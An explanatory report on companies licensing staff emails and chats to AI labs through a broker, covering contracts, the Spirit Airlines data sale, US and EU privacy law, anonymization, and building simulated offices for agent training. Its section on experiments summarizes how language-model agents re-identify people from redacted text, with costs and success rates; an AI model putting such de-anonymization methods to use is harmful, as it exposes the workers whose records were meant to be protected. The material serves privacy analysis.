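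It is easy to define permitted uses too broadly. SmarterArticles reports that Google wrote to the developers that the code would help "improve Google's developer tools and products", and mentioned AI only on a linked page. A supplier of office records can be more specific. It might allow a lab to test and train agents in a simulated office, but forbid it to train a model to predict the text of the messages. That kind of training makes the model more likely to repeat passages from them later. The supplier could also forbid attempts to identify the people in the records. It would find it much harder to obtain a ban on building competing products from a lab that sells a general-purpose model to everyone.

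These limits do little to protect a supplier if nobody can check whether the lab follows them. The supplier's contract is with Ooak, which keeps its customers' names confidential, so the supplier may not know which lab to audit. An independent auditor could inspect the lab's use of the records under a confidentiality agreement and report only whether the lab kept to the terms. Ooak would have to secure the right to such an audit in its contracts with the labs, and a lab that won't reveal what data it needs is unlikely to welcome one.

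The liability clause determines who pays after a leak or a client's lawsuit. If Ooak limits its liability to the fee, the firm in the example would recover at most $500,000 of a $5 million loss. Even if Ooak accepts unlimited liability, the firm can recover only what Ooak or its insurer can pay. Ooak may also want the supplier to guarantee that it had the right to license the records, which could leave the supplier paying a lab's legal costs. A change in the law could also interrupt the deal. A bill in Washington state would ban sales of workers' records even with the names removed, according to *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026). The contract should state whether the supplier keeps the fee if such a law prevents delivery.

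A deletion clause has to cover Ooak's original extract, the altered copy, the finished environments, every lab's copies and the backups. It should set a deadline and require written confirmation. If the clause binds only Ooak, the labs can keep their copies.

A lab that deletes a supplier's records can no longer train on them, but its model keeps whatever habits it learned from them. The changes from practising on those records mix with the changes from millions of other attempts, so no separate part of the model holds what came from that supplier. The lab could go back to a version from before it used the records and repeat all the later training, but that would be very expensive. Methods that try to make a trained model forget particular material are cheaper but can leave traces of it. The lab may also have used the model's output to train newer models, which a promise to delete "the data"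 wouldn't cover. A supplier with doubts is therefore better off withdrawing before it approves the release.

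## Whether a company may sell its workers' messages

A supplier's contract with Ooak can pass on only the rights the supplier has. The supplier may own its records and still be unable to sell them, because they contain other people's personal data or because it has promised its clients confidentiality.

Suppose a sales manager emails a client to apologise for a late invoice and explains that a colleague in accounts is having surgery. The firm owns the mail server and can normally keep and use the email. But the email contains personal data about the manager, the client's contact and the colleague, whose health information has special protection in Europe. The firm's contract with the client may also forbid it from sharing their correspondence.

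A company does not always own the copyright in its records. In the United States, an employer usually owns the copyright in what employees write as part of their jobs. In France, employees generally keep it under the Intellectual Property Code unless a contract transfers it, with software as the main exception. Most routine emails are probably too unoriginal for copyright, but a long report may qualify, and the copyright in letters from outsiders normally belongs to whoever wrote them. A French supplier should therefore be careful about guaranteeing to Ooak that it owns everything in its files.

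A message that a company owns can still be personal data. In June 2025 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for employment disputes, confirmed that emails an employee sends or receives on a work account are that employee's personal data.

### The Spirit Airlines sale

Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier, stopped flying in May 2026 and auctioned its internal data to raise money for its creditors. Google won in August with a $10 million bid, ahead of Mercor's $7.5 million (Hong, 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*). Google wanted the data to improve its products and AI models.

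The sale included roughly 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, along with spreadsheets and calendars. George Washington University's *Google Buys Spirit Airlines Data to Boost AI Capabilities* (2026), citing court records, also lists about 30 million lines of code and more than 175,000 employee records. Spirit left out its 97.5 million passenger profiles and about 50 million loyalty programme records. According to the sale agreement, the employee data went back to 1986 and included time cards, payroll records and tax forms (Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, 2026).

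If the 600 million messages accounted for the whole price, Google paid about 1.7 cents per message, and Mercor offered 1.25 cents. With the much higher count in SmarterArticles, the price falls to 0.4 cents. The counts may differ because an email to 20 colleagues can sit in 21 mailboxes. Both prices are rough, because Google was also buying code and other files, and Spirit later withdrew some records. They are low compared with Ooak's fees. A supplier paid $500,000 for two million messages would get 25 cents per message.

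The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, the union for Spirit's cabin crew, objected in the bankruptcy court that the agreement protected passengers much better than employees, although most of the sensitive material was about employees. The union was not trying to stop Spirit from selling data. Hong reports that it also worried that the altered records would keep their "referential integrity", meaning that the same substitute stands for the same person throughout. A reader could then follow one flight attendant from a timetable to a disciplinary letter and perhaps work out who it was.

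American bankruptcy law helps explain the imbalance. When a bankrupt company wants to sell customers' personal information against its own privacy policy, the court may need to appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman to examine the sale. The law defines that information as what people provide to get a product or service for personal or household use, which doesn't include an employee's payroll record. In October, Spirit's ombudsman credited the two companies with "consequential steps" to protect consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*, and recommended that the judge approve the sale without passengers' personal information.

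By then the law professor Seema Patel and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, D.C., had filed a brief supporting the union. A group of 121 members of Congress had also criticised the sale.

The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, after Google and Spirit accepted new terms. The companies agreed to exclude health and medical data, alcohol and drug test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents (Smalley, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, 2026). Another company will remove identities from the remaining data, and an independent reviewer, chosen in consultation with the unions, will then check it. Google may not try to identify anyone, and must keep the data confidential and process it in a secure environment (Shepardson, *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data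 sale*, 2026). The union called the result a historic win for workers' privacy (Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants*, 2026).

Judge Sean Lane approved the sale at a hearing on 17 November. The union had made its withdrawal conditional on a written order that matched the terms it had filed, according to EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026). In October, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, both lawyers at EPIC, had pointed out that employees could not enforce Google's promise under contract law because the original agreement was between Spirit and Google. A court order gives the union a better chance of getting a judge to act if Google breaks the terms, although someone would first have to notice the breach.

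Lane found that the procedures for removing identities complied with the applicable data-protection laws. He didn't have to decide how far employees can object to such a sale, because the unions had settled. Experts had called the legal questions novel in Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection*, and most of those questions remain open.

The case is also a poor guide to what happens when a company that is not bankrupt licenses its records. Spirit needed a judge's permission and had to describe the data in public filings. Even so, union members and staff found the auction plan "buried" in the bankruptcy papers, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*. An American company that signs with Ooak files nothing in court, and its employees may never hear of the deal.

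### What American law allows

No general federal law forbids employers to sell their workers' messages, but narrower rules cover some of the contents. For example, the Americans with Disabilities Act makes employers keep certain medical information confidential. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that breaks its privacy promises. EPIC's *Who's Got the Power* (2026) argues that federal labour law doesn't adequately protect workers from employers who use data against unions.

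More than 20 states have general privacy laws, but Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji note that most American privacy laws exclude workers. California is the main exception. Since 2023 its Consumer Privacy Act has covered employees of businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, and of some smaller businesses that trade heavily in personal data. These employers have to tell staff what they collect and let them opt out of the sale of their personal information. Disclosing data for money counts as a sale, so an employer can't avoid the rule by calling the deal a licence.

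California doesn't treat properly de-identified information as personal information, so an employer can sell de-identified records without offering the opt-out. To qualify, the employer must take reasonable steps to keep the records unidentifiable, publicly commit not to re-identify anyone, and bind recipients by contract to the same rules.

Washington state's proposed Worker Data Privacy Act would ban sales of even de-identified records. Representative Mary Fosse, the bill's sponsor, says current Washington law lets employers treat workers' emails and Slack messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs", Wilkins reports.

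Neither chamber had voted on the bill by early December 2026. It was partly a response to Spirit's collapse, which came after the legislature's 2026 session had ended, and the next session starts in January 2027. The bill is separate from HB 1672, an earlier Washington bill about how employers monitor their staff. Passage is far from certain. *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation* (Kaste, 2026) reports that the state's lawmakers wrote the 2019 privacy bill that other states used as a model, but still hadn't passed a general privacy law of their own by August.

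A ban on selling de-identified records would treat a carefully altered stock table the same as a private chat, and employers would have less reason to pay for good anonymization if it didn't affect what they could sell. But workers wouldn't have to trust a process they can't inspect.

A broader bill before Congress, the *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would limit how employers collect and use worker data, according to EPIC, which supports it. Representative Chris Deluzio introduced the bill.

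### European rules for a Paris company

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much stricter. It applies to what Ooak's Paris office does with personal data even if the supplier is American. No data-protection regulator, including France's CNIL, has published a ruling on Ooak, so the analysis below applies the general rules to the business as Ooak describes it.

**Legal basis.** Every use of personal data needs one of six legal grounds. Consent is a weak ground at work because it counts only if a person can refuse freely, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers that employees rarely can. An employee can also withdraw consent later, when the lab may already have the data.

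The more likely ground is "legitimate interests". A company relying on it has to identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and weigh that interest against those of the people concerned. The board accepted in December 2024 that the ground can support the development of AI models, depending on the facts, including whether people could reasonably expect the use.

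The closest precedent may be an October 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. The court ruled that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate, but it doubted that the sale was necessary, because the association could have asked its members first. A supplier that wants to sell its staff's correspondence would face the same objection. It can reduce the problem by letting employees opt out, even if it doesn't rely on their consent.

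A company that relies on legitimate interests to sell messages needs an additional exception, such as explicit consent, for those about health, religion, trade union membership and other sensitive subjects. Few of the other exceptions would fit a commercial sale. Office chats often include health details such as sick days, so a supplier has to filter these out before Ooak copies anything.

An employee writes an email to arrange a delivery, and the company later wants to use it to train someone else's AI model. The GDPR allows this reuse without consent only if the new purpose is compatible with the original one or a specific law permits it. Factors in judging compatibility include any link between the purposes, the relationship between the company and the person, the possible consequences, and safeguards such as pseudonymization. The safeguards favour Ooak, but the weak link between arranging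 a delivery and training an AI model and the employer's power over the employee count against it.

European regulators took the view in 2014 that anonymization can be a compatible use if it is reliable. If the supplier anonymizes the records on its own systems and Ooak receives only the result, the supplier therefore mainly has to justify the anonymization. If Ooak copies the original mailboxes first, both companies also have to justify the copying. Ooak could argue that at that stage it is only a contractor following the supplier's instructions, but that argument is hard to sustain because Ooak also decides what to build from the records and sells the product.

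The supplier has to tell employees about the new purpose before using their data for it. Ooak, which gets the data from the supplier, normally has its own duty to inform people within a month, unless this would take disproportionate effort. That exception might excuse Ooak from tracing everyone who ever wrote to a supplier, but it is a weak reason not to inform staff, whom the supplier could reach with one email.

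A supplier that replaces the names may still have to tell employees about the sale. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an EU banking agency, that an organisation had to tell commenters who would receive their comments, even if the recipient could not identify the commenters. Employees who know about a sale can object to it, and a company relying on legitimate interests as its legal basis then needs compelling reasons to continue.

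**Works councils.** French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council, the *comité social et économique*, on matters that affect the organisation and general running of the business. Ooak's usual suppliers are that large. The Labour Code doesn't mention selling records for AI training, so a supplier could argue that a one-off extract changes nothing about how people work. A council would answer that it clearly should be consulted on a sale of the staff's correspondence, and that Ooak's software needs access to the staff's tools. The council gives an opinion and can't veto the deal, but French judges can suspend a project if the employer skipped a required consultation. Consulting would probably take a supplier a month or two, which is worth it to protect a fee of $500,000.

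French employees keep some privacy in their work mailboxes. In a 2001 case involving the camera maker Nikon, the Cour de cassation ruled that an employer may not read messages identified as personal, even on a work computer and even if it has banned private use. Later rulings allow employers to presume that unmarked messages are professional. A supplier can therefore exclude everything marked "personal", but this leaves in unmarked messages about private matters, such as a divorce, and an employer's right to open those messages doesn't include a right to sell them.

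**Transfers to the United States.** If the altered records are still personal data, Ooak also needs a legal mechanism for sending them to an American lab. It can rely on the EU–US Data Privacy Framework if the lab has certified under it. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, and the challenger then appealed. If the lab has not certified, Ooak can use the European Commission's standard contract clauses, after checking whether American surveillance law would undermine them. If Ooak's San Francisco team works for a separate American company, giving the team access to the original emails would also be a transfer.

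These duties do not apply to a lab's copy if nobody can reasonably trace the altered records back to a person. They still apply to everything the supplier and Ooak do before the records become untraceable. The maximum fine for breaking the main rules is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which makes it €20 million for the small firms that supply Ooak.

### Promises to clients

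Ooak's suppliers include law and finance firms, whose duties to clients are separate from privacy law. A confidential merger plan may contain no personal data, so a firm could anonymize its records perfectly and still breach its duty to a client by selling them.

The strictest rule applies to French lawyers, whose professional secrecy covers their advice, their correspondence with clients and their case files. This duty has no time limit, breaking it is a crime, and under the profession's traditional view even the client can't release the lawyer from it. A French law firm would be safest licensing only records that contain nothing about client matters, such as those on its own purchasing or office management.

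American lawyers have more freedom to sell their records, because clients can consent. With a few exceptions, the American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to reveal information about a client's case without the client's informed consent. In 2024 the association advised lawyers to get that consent before putting client information into AI tools that learn from it, and warned that a standard paragraph in the engagement letter isn't enough. Selling files to train a model would seem to require at least the same consent. A firm with 400 clients in its files might have to ask most of them, and the records would have gaps where clients refused.

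French banks also have a statutory duty of secrecy, and many other finance firms have promised confidentiality in contracts. If a contract only forbids the firm to disclose a client's information, the firm could argue that a heavily altered file discloses nothing. But many confidentiality clauses also allow the firm to use the information only to serve that client. Training an AI agent is a different use, however well the firm hides the client's name.

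The other details in a record often reveal more than the names do. Suppose an investment adviser's file describes a bid for the second-largest cement maker in a small country, in a month when newspapers reported only one such bid. If both companies' names were replaced, people in the industry would still recognise the deal. Changing the country, the product and the dates would hide it better, but the adviser's reasoning, which is what the lab wants, might then no longer make sense.

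Before signing, a supplier should sort its client contracts into those that allow the sale, those that require the client's agreement, and those that forbid it. Ooak can't do this reliably from outside the company. In the earlier example of a $500,000 offer, the legal review cost $60,000, but it could cost far more if the supplier is a law firm.

### The argument between sellers and workers

The sellers can fairly say that the messages are business records. The company paid people to produce them and already shows them to auditors, software providers and potential buyers of the business. It has agreed on a limited scope with Ooak, and Ooak removes the names. The money can also matter a great deal to a seller, as it did to Cielo24 when the company closed.

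Workers can reply that an auditor reads the files to do a job for the company and doesn't sell what it learned. They also have to take the removal of names on trust. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy startup Cloaked, told Smalley that whenever someone copies, licenses or leaks such a dataset, "someone always finds an opening to connect all the data points". "Always" is too strong, but each copy adds risk, and employees bear much of that risk while the employer gets the fee. The income may not reach the staff, either. Sara Nelson, the president of the Spirit flight attendants' union, told Hong that they were still waiting for their accrued vacation and sick pay when the airline put its data up for sale.

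The workers' case starts with consent. They wrote these messages to do their jobs, and in 2015 they had no reason to imagine a market for AI training data. Sellers answer that companies rarely ask staff before putting business records to a new use, and that asking everyone would ruin the product. Opt-outs would indeed damage it. If 10% of employees opted out and a typical thread had five participants, about 41% of threads (1 − 0.9^5) would include someone who had refused. Ooak would have to drop those threads or cut people out of them, and the links between messages are much of what it is selling. But the damage to the product doesn't show that workers have no claim to be asked.

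Workers also get no share of the fee unless their employer chooses to give them one. In the $500,000 example, a quarter of the fee would be $625 for each of the 200 employees. An employer would say that salaries have already paid for the work, as they have for everything else it sells. That is true of the reports and spreadsheets but less convincing for the jokes, complaints and half-formed ideas in the chat, which nobody was paid to produce for sale and which may be part of the realism a lab is paying for.

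The most serious worry is about jobs. A lab that trains an agent on an accounts team's records is trying to build an agent that can do accounts work, and the team's employer may later rent it. A seller can reply that one firm's records make almost no difference, because labs will train their agents on somebody's records anyway, and that a better tool may help the team rather than replace it. Both could be true. But if one firm's refusal can't protect its staff, workers have reason to seek a law or a collective agreement rather than welcome the sale.

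The Spirit unions gained a lot by bargaining collectively, but the reported terms include no payment to employees and don't stop Google from training agents to do their work. Most American workers have no union. Cherika Carter of the Washington State Labor Council, a union federation, argued for the state's bill on those grounds, saying it would protect "every worker, whether they have a union or not".

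## Removing names and secrets from the records

Even a supplier with the right to license its records has to trust Ooak to remove names and secrets. Ooak's software replaces each person's name with the same substitute across email threads, project tickets and file metadata (the hidden details attached to a file, such as its author). Automated checks flag and remove other identifying details, and Ooak's staff then review each dataset. Finally, the supplier inspects a sample and approves the release. Shao reports these steps but gives no error rate for any of them.

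Appen, another broker that licenses company data for AI labs, says on its sales page, *Enterprise data to advance frontier AI*, that its anonymization is automated and its engineers don't review the content. Ooak's human reviewers may catch a nickname that software missed, but using them means more strangers see the messages.

### An order for late seals

In this invented example, Claire Fontaine is head of purchasing at Delmas, a pump maker in Lyon. On Friday 14 March 2025, she emails Karim Benali, the warehouse manager. She writes that the wholesaler Norvalve is late again with the seals for the Port-Marin desalination plant and asks him to find another source. She adds that she will be away on Monday for her son's operation. Karim replies that he has ordered 400 seals from Sealtec at €2.10 each, compared with Norvalve's €1.80. He records the switch in ticket 4471 and closes the ticket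 when the seals arrive on 28 March.

An altered version might look like this:

| Detail | Original | Altered | What the task still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Claire Fontaine; "cfontaine" in the ticket | Anne Mercier; "amercier" | The same person in both tools |
| Wholesalers | Norvalve, Sealtec | Two invented names | Which one was late |
| Project | Port-Marin desalination plant | A food factory | A client with a deadline |
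| Dates | 14 and 28 March | 7 and 21 February | A two-week gap, and the same weekdays |
| Prices | €1.80 and €2.10 | €2.70 and €3.15 | The second price is a sixth higher |
| Absence | Her son's operation | "Away on Monday" | Only that she is away |

The software has to make these changes consistently across all the records. If it moved the dates in the email but not in the ticket, the records could show the seals arriving before anyone ordered them. It also can't blank out every number, because an agent then couldn't weigh the higher price against the delay.

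A reader could still identify Claire after her name is changed to "Anne Mercier". Claire runs purchasing at a French pump maker that nearly missed a deadline on a large project in early 2025. Competitors might guess the company from that, and a stranger might find a LinkedIn profile on which Claire mentions the project. Changing the dates gives only partial protection, because a single message about a national rail strike would reveal the five-week shift and therefore every original date. Claire's writing style also remains in the records, so if she opens every request with the same joke, her colleagues will recognise her despite the new name.

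### The links that make the records useful

Suppose 2,000 people in France run purchasing for a manufacturer. One email shows that the person's firm makes pumps, which is true of one in 50, so 40 candidates remain. A ticket shows that the firm is near Lyon, which leaves four. A calendar entry about a visit to a client probably leaves one. Each record is harmless by itself, but a reader can link all three to the same person because they use the same substitute for the name. The flight attendants' union had the same worry about Spirit's data.

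If Ooak replaced a person's name with a different substitute in every document, nobody could tell that the person who complained about Norvalve also approved the new order. According to Butcher, Ooak also builds knowledge graphs, which map how a company's people, files and decisions connect.

A possible compromise is to change the substitute names between tasks. Claire could be Anne Mercier in the seal order and have a different name in a task about hiring. A lab would find it harder to piece together a record of three years of her working life, but it also couldn't use the records to teach an agent which colleagues prove reliable over many months.

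### Small error rates and large datasets

A detector that finds 99% of identifiers misses 10,000 out of every million. If Ooak's staff caught nine in ten of those, 1,000 would remain. They might well catch fewer, because people and software tend to miss the same identifiers, such as initials and misspelt names.

The risk to one person can be much higher than 1%. If Claire's name appears 500 times and the software has an independent 1% chance of missing each mention, the chance that at least one survives is 99.3% (1 − 0.99^500). One surviving "thanks, Claire" in a reply to Anne Mercier exposes Claire in every tool. In practice, software with a staff list can replace every exact match, so most errors should involve nicknames, typos and people outside the company.

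Many detectors find far fewer than 99% of private details. Constantin (2026), in *Opami founder says ‘your business is none of AI’s business’*, reports a test by Opami, a Lisbon startup that sells a privacy filter. The test used 1,558 documents in 39 languages, containing 36,595 private details. Opami's own model missed 8.3% of them, Google Cloud DLP 59.5%, OpenAI Privacy Filter 63.9% and Microsoft Presidio 68.6%. Opami's founder built the model and ran every test himself, and he didn't tune the rival products to the data, so the gaps may overstate Opami's advantage. On four benchmarks built by others, Opami's model found between 94.9% and 98.2% of the details, and even the highest of those rates would miss 18,000 in a million.

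Most of what Opami's model missed was in long English legal documents, so it may also do poorly on law firms' records. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of anonymization tools, found that the risk of someone being identified after Presidio had processed a text was almost twice as high outside English. Ooak's suppliers are mostly European, so it should measure errors separately for each language in a dataset.

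The supplier's sample is good for finding systematic faults, but it can miss rare leaks. If the software left every email signature untouched, 50 messages would be enough to show it. However, even if a sample of 3,000 messages contained no leaks, the two million messages in the earlier example could still contain nearly 2,000.

Reading random messages also does little to test the links, because the reader sees one fact about Anne Mercier and not the other 400. The supplier should choose a few employees, including some with unusual jobs, and read everything that appears under their substitutes. It could also pay an outside specialist, bound by a strict confidentiality agreement, to try to identify those employees.

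### Experiments on identifying people

Language models have made it much easier to identify people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. They removed the direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts and asked an AI agent with web access to name each person. It identified 226 of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right.

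Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so trying everyone at a 200-person supplier would cost $200 to $800. However, these users had never hidden who they were, so they were easier to find than most people. The team also tested the agent on 33 partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. The agent seemed to identify nine of the scientists, but the researchers had no answer key and had to judge the matches themselves.

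Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, used artificial interviews so that they would know whom each one described. A language model wrote 822 interviews about people's work, each using public facts about a real person who had taken questions on the discussion site Reddit. Wen and Li then removed the direct identifiers and tested whether 15 combinations of models and settings could name the person. The best five named the right person 47% to 48% of the time.

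They tried several defences on 143 interviews in which at least one model had succeeded:

| Change to the interview | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No further change | 75.1% |
| Software masks names, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Software masks them, then a model rewords the text | 45.9% |
| A model replaces identifying details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |

After the first kind of masking, at least one model could still identify 85.3% of the people from ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned alongside a project and a time span. Using false details is probably closest to Ooak's approach, since Ooak changes names, dates and proprietary content. The false details prevented every model from identifying the person in 44 interviews, but at least one model still did so in the other 99. Some models detected that the false details contradicted the rest and treated them as transcription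 errors.

These rates are too high to apply to an average employee. Wen and Li chose people with a public web presence, and the defence test left out the interviews that no model had solved. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's published set, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. An office worker may have little online beyond a LinkedIn page. But Ooak's records might hold thousands of messages from one person, while an interview has eight rounds of questions.

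A person's writing can also link their anonymous messages to others they have written. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested this on messages people sent to AI models. The researchers linked at least one conversation to its author for 50% to 75% of users in a collection of coding sessions, but for only about 10% in a collection of general chats. Tools that rewrote the text made almost no difference. The method also accepted 10% of false matches, so a match would narrow the search but wouldn't prove who wrote a message. Office messages may be closer to the coding sessions if people keep returning to the same projects.

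All these experiments concern someone reading the text, so they apply to a lab's copy of the records whether or not the lab uses it for reinforcement learning. They don't measure what a finished model would reveal to its users.

### Vouteau's reply

Vouteau responds to privacy concerns by saying that Ooak and the labs care about "how work gets done, and not who is doing what". That is probably true of the labs' motives, since an agent can learn to reorder seals without Claire's real name.

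But how she works also helps identify her. The role, project and time span that exposed Wen and Li's interviewees all describe work. A lab also needs some information about who is who, because an agent should give a warning from the warehouse manager more weight than a guess from a new intern. And although the lab isn't interested in names, a thief could still misuse the records, as could a contractor who recognised a former colleague.

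Removing names and numbers can also remove information a model needs to do the work. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a language model read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and estimate whether the credit agency S&P would downgrade them within a year. The model predicted downgrades better from the original transcripts than from versions with names and numbers masked. In one of their examples, 10,000 job cuts might signal collapse at a struggling retailer but discipline at a profitable technology company. The two announcements look the same once the names and numbers are masked.

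Keeping either the numbers or the names of companies and executives recovered more of the lost information than keeping the places. Ooak may lose less, since it can replace the real company with a realistic one instead of leaving a blank. The experiment tested a model that reads documents and makes predictions, so it doesn't show how much masking would weaken reinforcement learning.

### Client names and trade secrets

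Filters for personal data mainly detect things like names, phone numbers and addresses, so a supplier's client list can pass through one that isn't set to detect company names. Opami's main comparison used Presidio with Microsoft's default settings, and turning on detection of organisation names raised the share it hid from 31.4% to 36.4%.

Trade secrets are even harder to remove because they have no standard form. Suppose Delmas adds 8% to every quote for a port authority because ports pay late. That rule contains no personal data, and one of Ooak's reviewers could easily mistake it for routine arithmetic, but a rival would like to know it. Ooak could change the port to a hospital and the 8% to 5%, but the new rule might be wrong, and an agent trained on it would then learn to price quotes incorrectly.

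Vouteau's distinction is least reassuring for trade secrets, where the company wants to hide how it does the work. If the labs are paying for methods, removing every name does nothing to protect a valuable method.

Only the supplier can find most of these secrets. It should search for project codenames and abbreviations as well as client and product names. It should also ask each department which of its methods a competitor would pay for, and leave out the folders that describe them. Passwords and access keys often appear in old chats, so the supplier should replace any that still work before Ooak copies anything.

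### What a trained model might repeat

A lab's model could also repeat details from the records to its users. In Wen and Li's experiment, three of the models still named 15% to 28% of the interviewees without web access, using what they had learned in training. But those people had public web pages, whose contents may have appeared many times in the training text. Claire's email about the seals exists in only a few mailboxes, so a model may be less likely to retain it.

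*Sleeping Secrets* (2026) studies how fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of examples, can revive the risk that a model gives out personal data. Its main test uses real addresses from the emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The researchers took a name from each address, so that alice.smith@domain.com would belong to Alice Smith. They also built altered versions of the test to check whether a model that answered correctly had memorized Alice's address or had guessed it because addresses usually follow this pattern. If Ooak changed a name in a message but left the address above it the same, the change would not hide the person.

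Reinforcement learning probably carries less risk of this kind. In the usual method, the lab reinforces what the model writes and does, and doesn't train it to predict the emails it reads. Training can still reinforce an email's text if the agent quotes it in a successful attempt, and the effect could build up over many repetitions of the task. The risk would be higher if the lab first fine-tuned the model on the records, or on example solutions that quote them. None of these experiments measured leakage from reinforcement learning, so their numbers don't directly apply to it.

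Good substitutes limit the damage in either case, because a model that memorized the altered email would repeat the substitute name, "Anne Mercier". The main danger comes from names the detector missed and trade secrets it wasn't designed to find.

### Where European law draws the line

Pseudonymization replaces names and other identifiers with consistent substitutes, and someone with the right extra information can reverse it. Anonymization makes people unidentifiable by any means reasonably likely to be used. The GDPR covers pseudonymized records, at least when held by someone who can reverse the process, but not anonymous ones. Ooak replaces names with stable substitutes, which is pseudonymization. The records would count as anonymous only if its other changes made the people in them unidentifiable by any means reasonably likely to be used.

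The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) clarified when pseudonymised data counts as personal data in EDPS v SRB, decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing European banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments about compensation. It replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back, as datenschutz-notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains, and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the people who wrote them. Some of them complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions and found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) set that ruling aside and sent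 the case back for another decision.

The judges held that a person's opinions are that person's personal data. They also held that coded records can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no reasonable way to identify anyone. According to the law journal eucrim's summary of the ruling, the sender must still inform people about who will receive their data, because that duty depends on the sender's own position when it collects the data.

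The records would remain personal data for Ooak while it kept the original extract or any list matching real names to substitutes. Deleting both would strengthen its argument that the records are no longer personal data, but the supplier would still have the originals and could probably match a distinctive altered email to the real one.

The lab's position is less certain. It doesn't have Ooak's list, and its contract can forbid it to identify anyone. Vouteau's point about motive is also stronger in law than in security, because the legal test depends on which means someone is reasonably likely to use. But a lab that builds web-searching agents can hardly say it lacks the means, and identification cost a few dollars per person in the Hacker News experiment. No court has decided how the test applies to office records. A cautious lab would treat its copy as personal data unless a serious attempt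 to identify people in it had failed.

European regulators have said that a trained model could itself contain personal data from its training, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anonymization at Crossroads as AI and Global Laws Pose Hurdles*.

The EU is revising these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council, which represents the member states, announced its position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Its position would keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymization, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. On the news site netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) described the position in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* as protecting trade secrets while weakening privacy and opening personal data to AI training. Until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a final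 text, Ooak and its suppliers have to work with the existing definition and the 2025 ruling.

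## Rebuilding the office and scoring the agent

Once the names and secrets have been removed from a supplier's records, Ooak still has to turn the altered files into an office where an agent can work. It has described parts of that job, but researchers who built simulated companies from scratch have published much more detail, and their designs suggest how the rest could be done.

The order for late seals can illustrate each step. In the altered records, Anne Mercier emails the warehouse manager on Friday 7 February 2025 to ask for another source of seals for a food factory, because the wholesaler, here called Hydrel, is late with them again. The manager orders 400 from a wholesaler called Jointec at €3.15 each, and they arrive on 21 February.

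A few more invented details make this a proper task. The project file calls for 400 seals by 24 February. The stock table shows 150 in the warehouse, but according to a chat message, another client has reserved them. A wholesaler called Rivoal offers the seals at €2.95 and promises them by 19 February. Rivoal is on the company's approved list, though the company has never ordered from it.

### From one order to one task

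The builder starts by finding everything that belongs to the order. A program can collect the ticket and delivery note by searching for the order number. Anne's email doesn't include the number because she wrote it before the order existed, so the program has to link it through the people, the product and the dates. The consistent substitute names and the knowledge graphs help it do this. Business Quarter describes the result as a reconstruction of the sequence of activities behind a task. Ooak Data also listed org charts among its records, which an agent could use to see whose approval it needs.

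The builder then picks a starting time, say 10:00 on 7 February, just after Anne's email arrives, and the agent takes the warehouse manager's place. Starting a day earlier would make the task harder, because the agent would have to notice that Hydrel was late. If the task started after lunch, the manager would already have placed the order.

An agent also needs the current date. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes Corecraft, a fictional computer-parts retailer built by Surge AI. The agent's standing instructions gave the date as 15 September 2025, but one model, Kimi K2 Turbo, still searched for orders from August 2024 when the task called for those from August 2025.

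The builder has to hide everything after 10:00 from the agent: the order to Jointec, the delivery note, the closed ticket and all later messages. The builder keeps these records for the grader.

The remaining records go into working tools, because the agent has to send messages, place an order and find that order in the system afterwards. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) uses real open-source programs for its invented software firm's code, documents, project tracking and chat. Corecraft instead has 23 tools that the agent calls by name, such as one for searching orders and one for processing returns. The whole retailer runs inside a container, a sealed software package that a lab can copy and restart in the same state. Each attempt gets its own copy, so an order in one attempt doesn't use up the stock in another.

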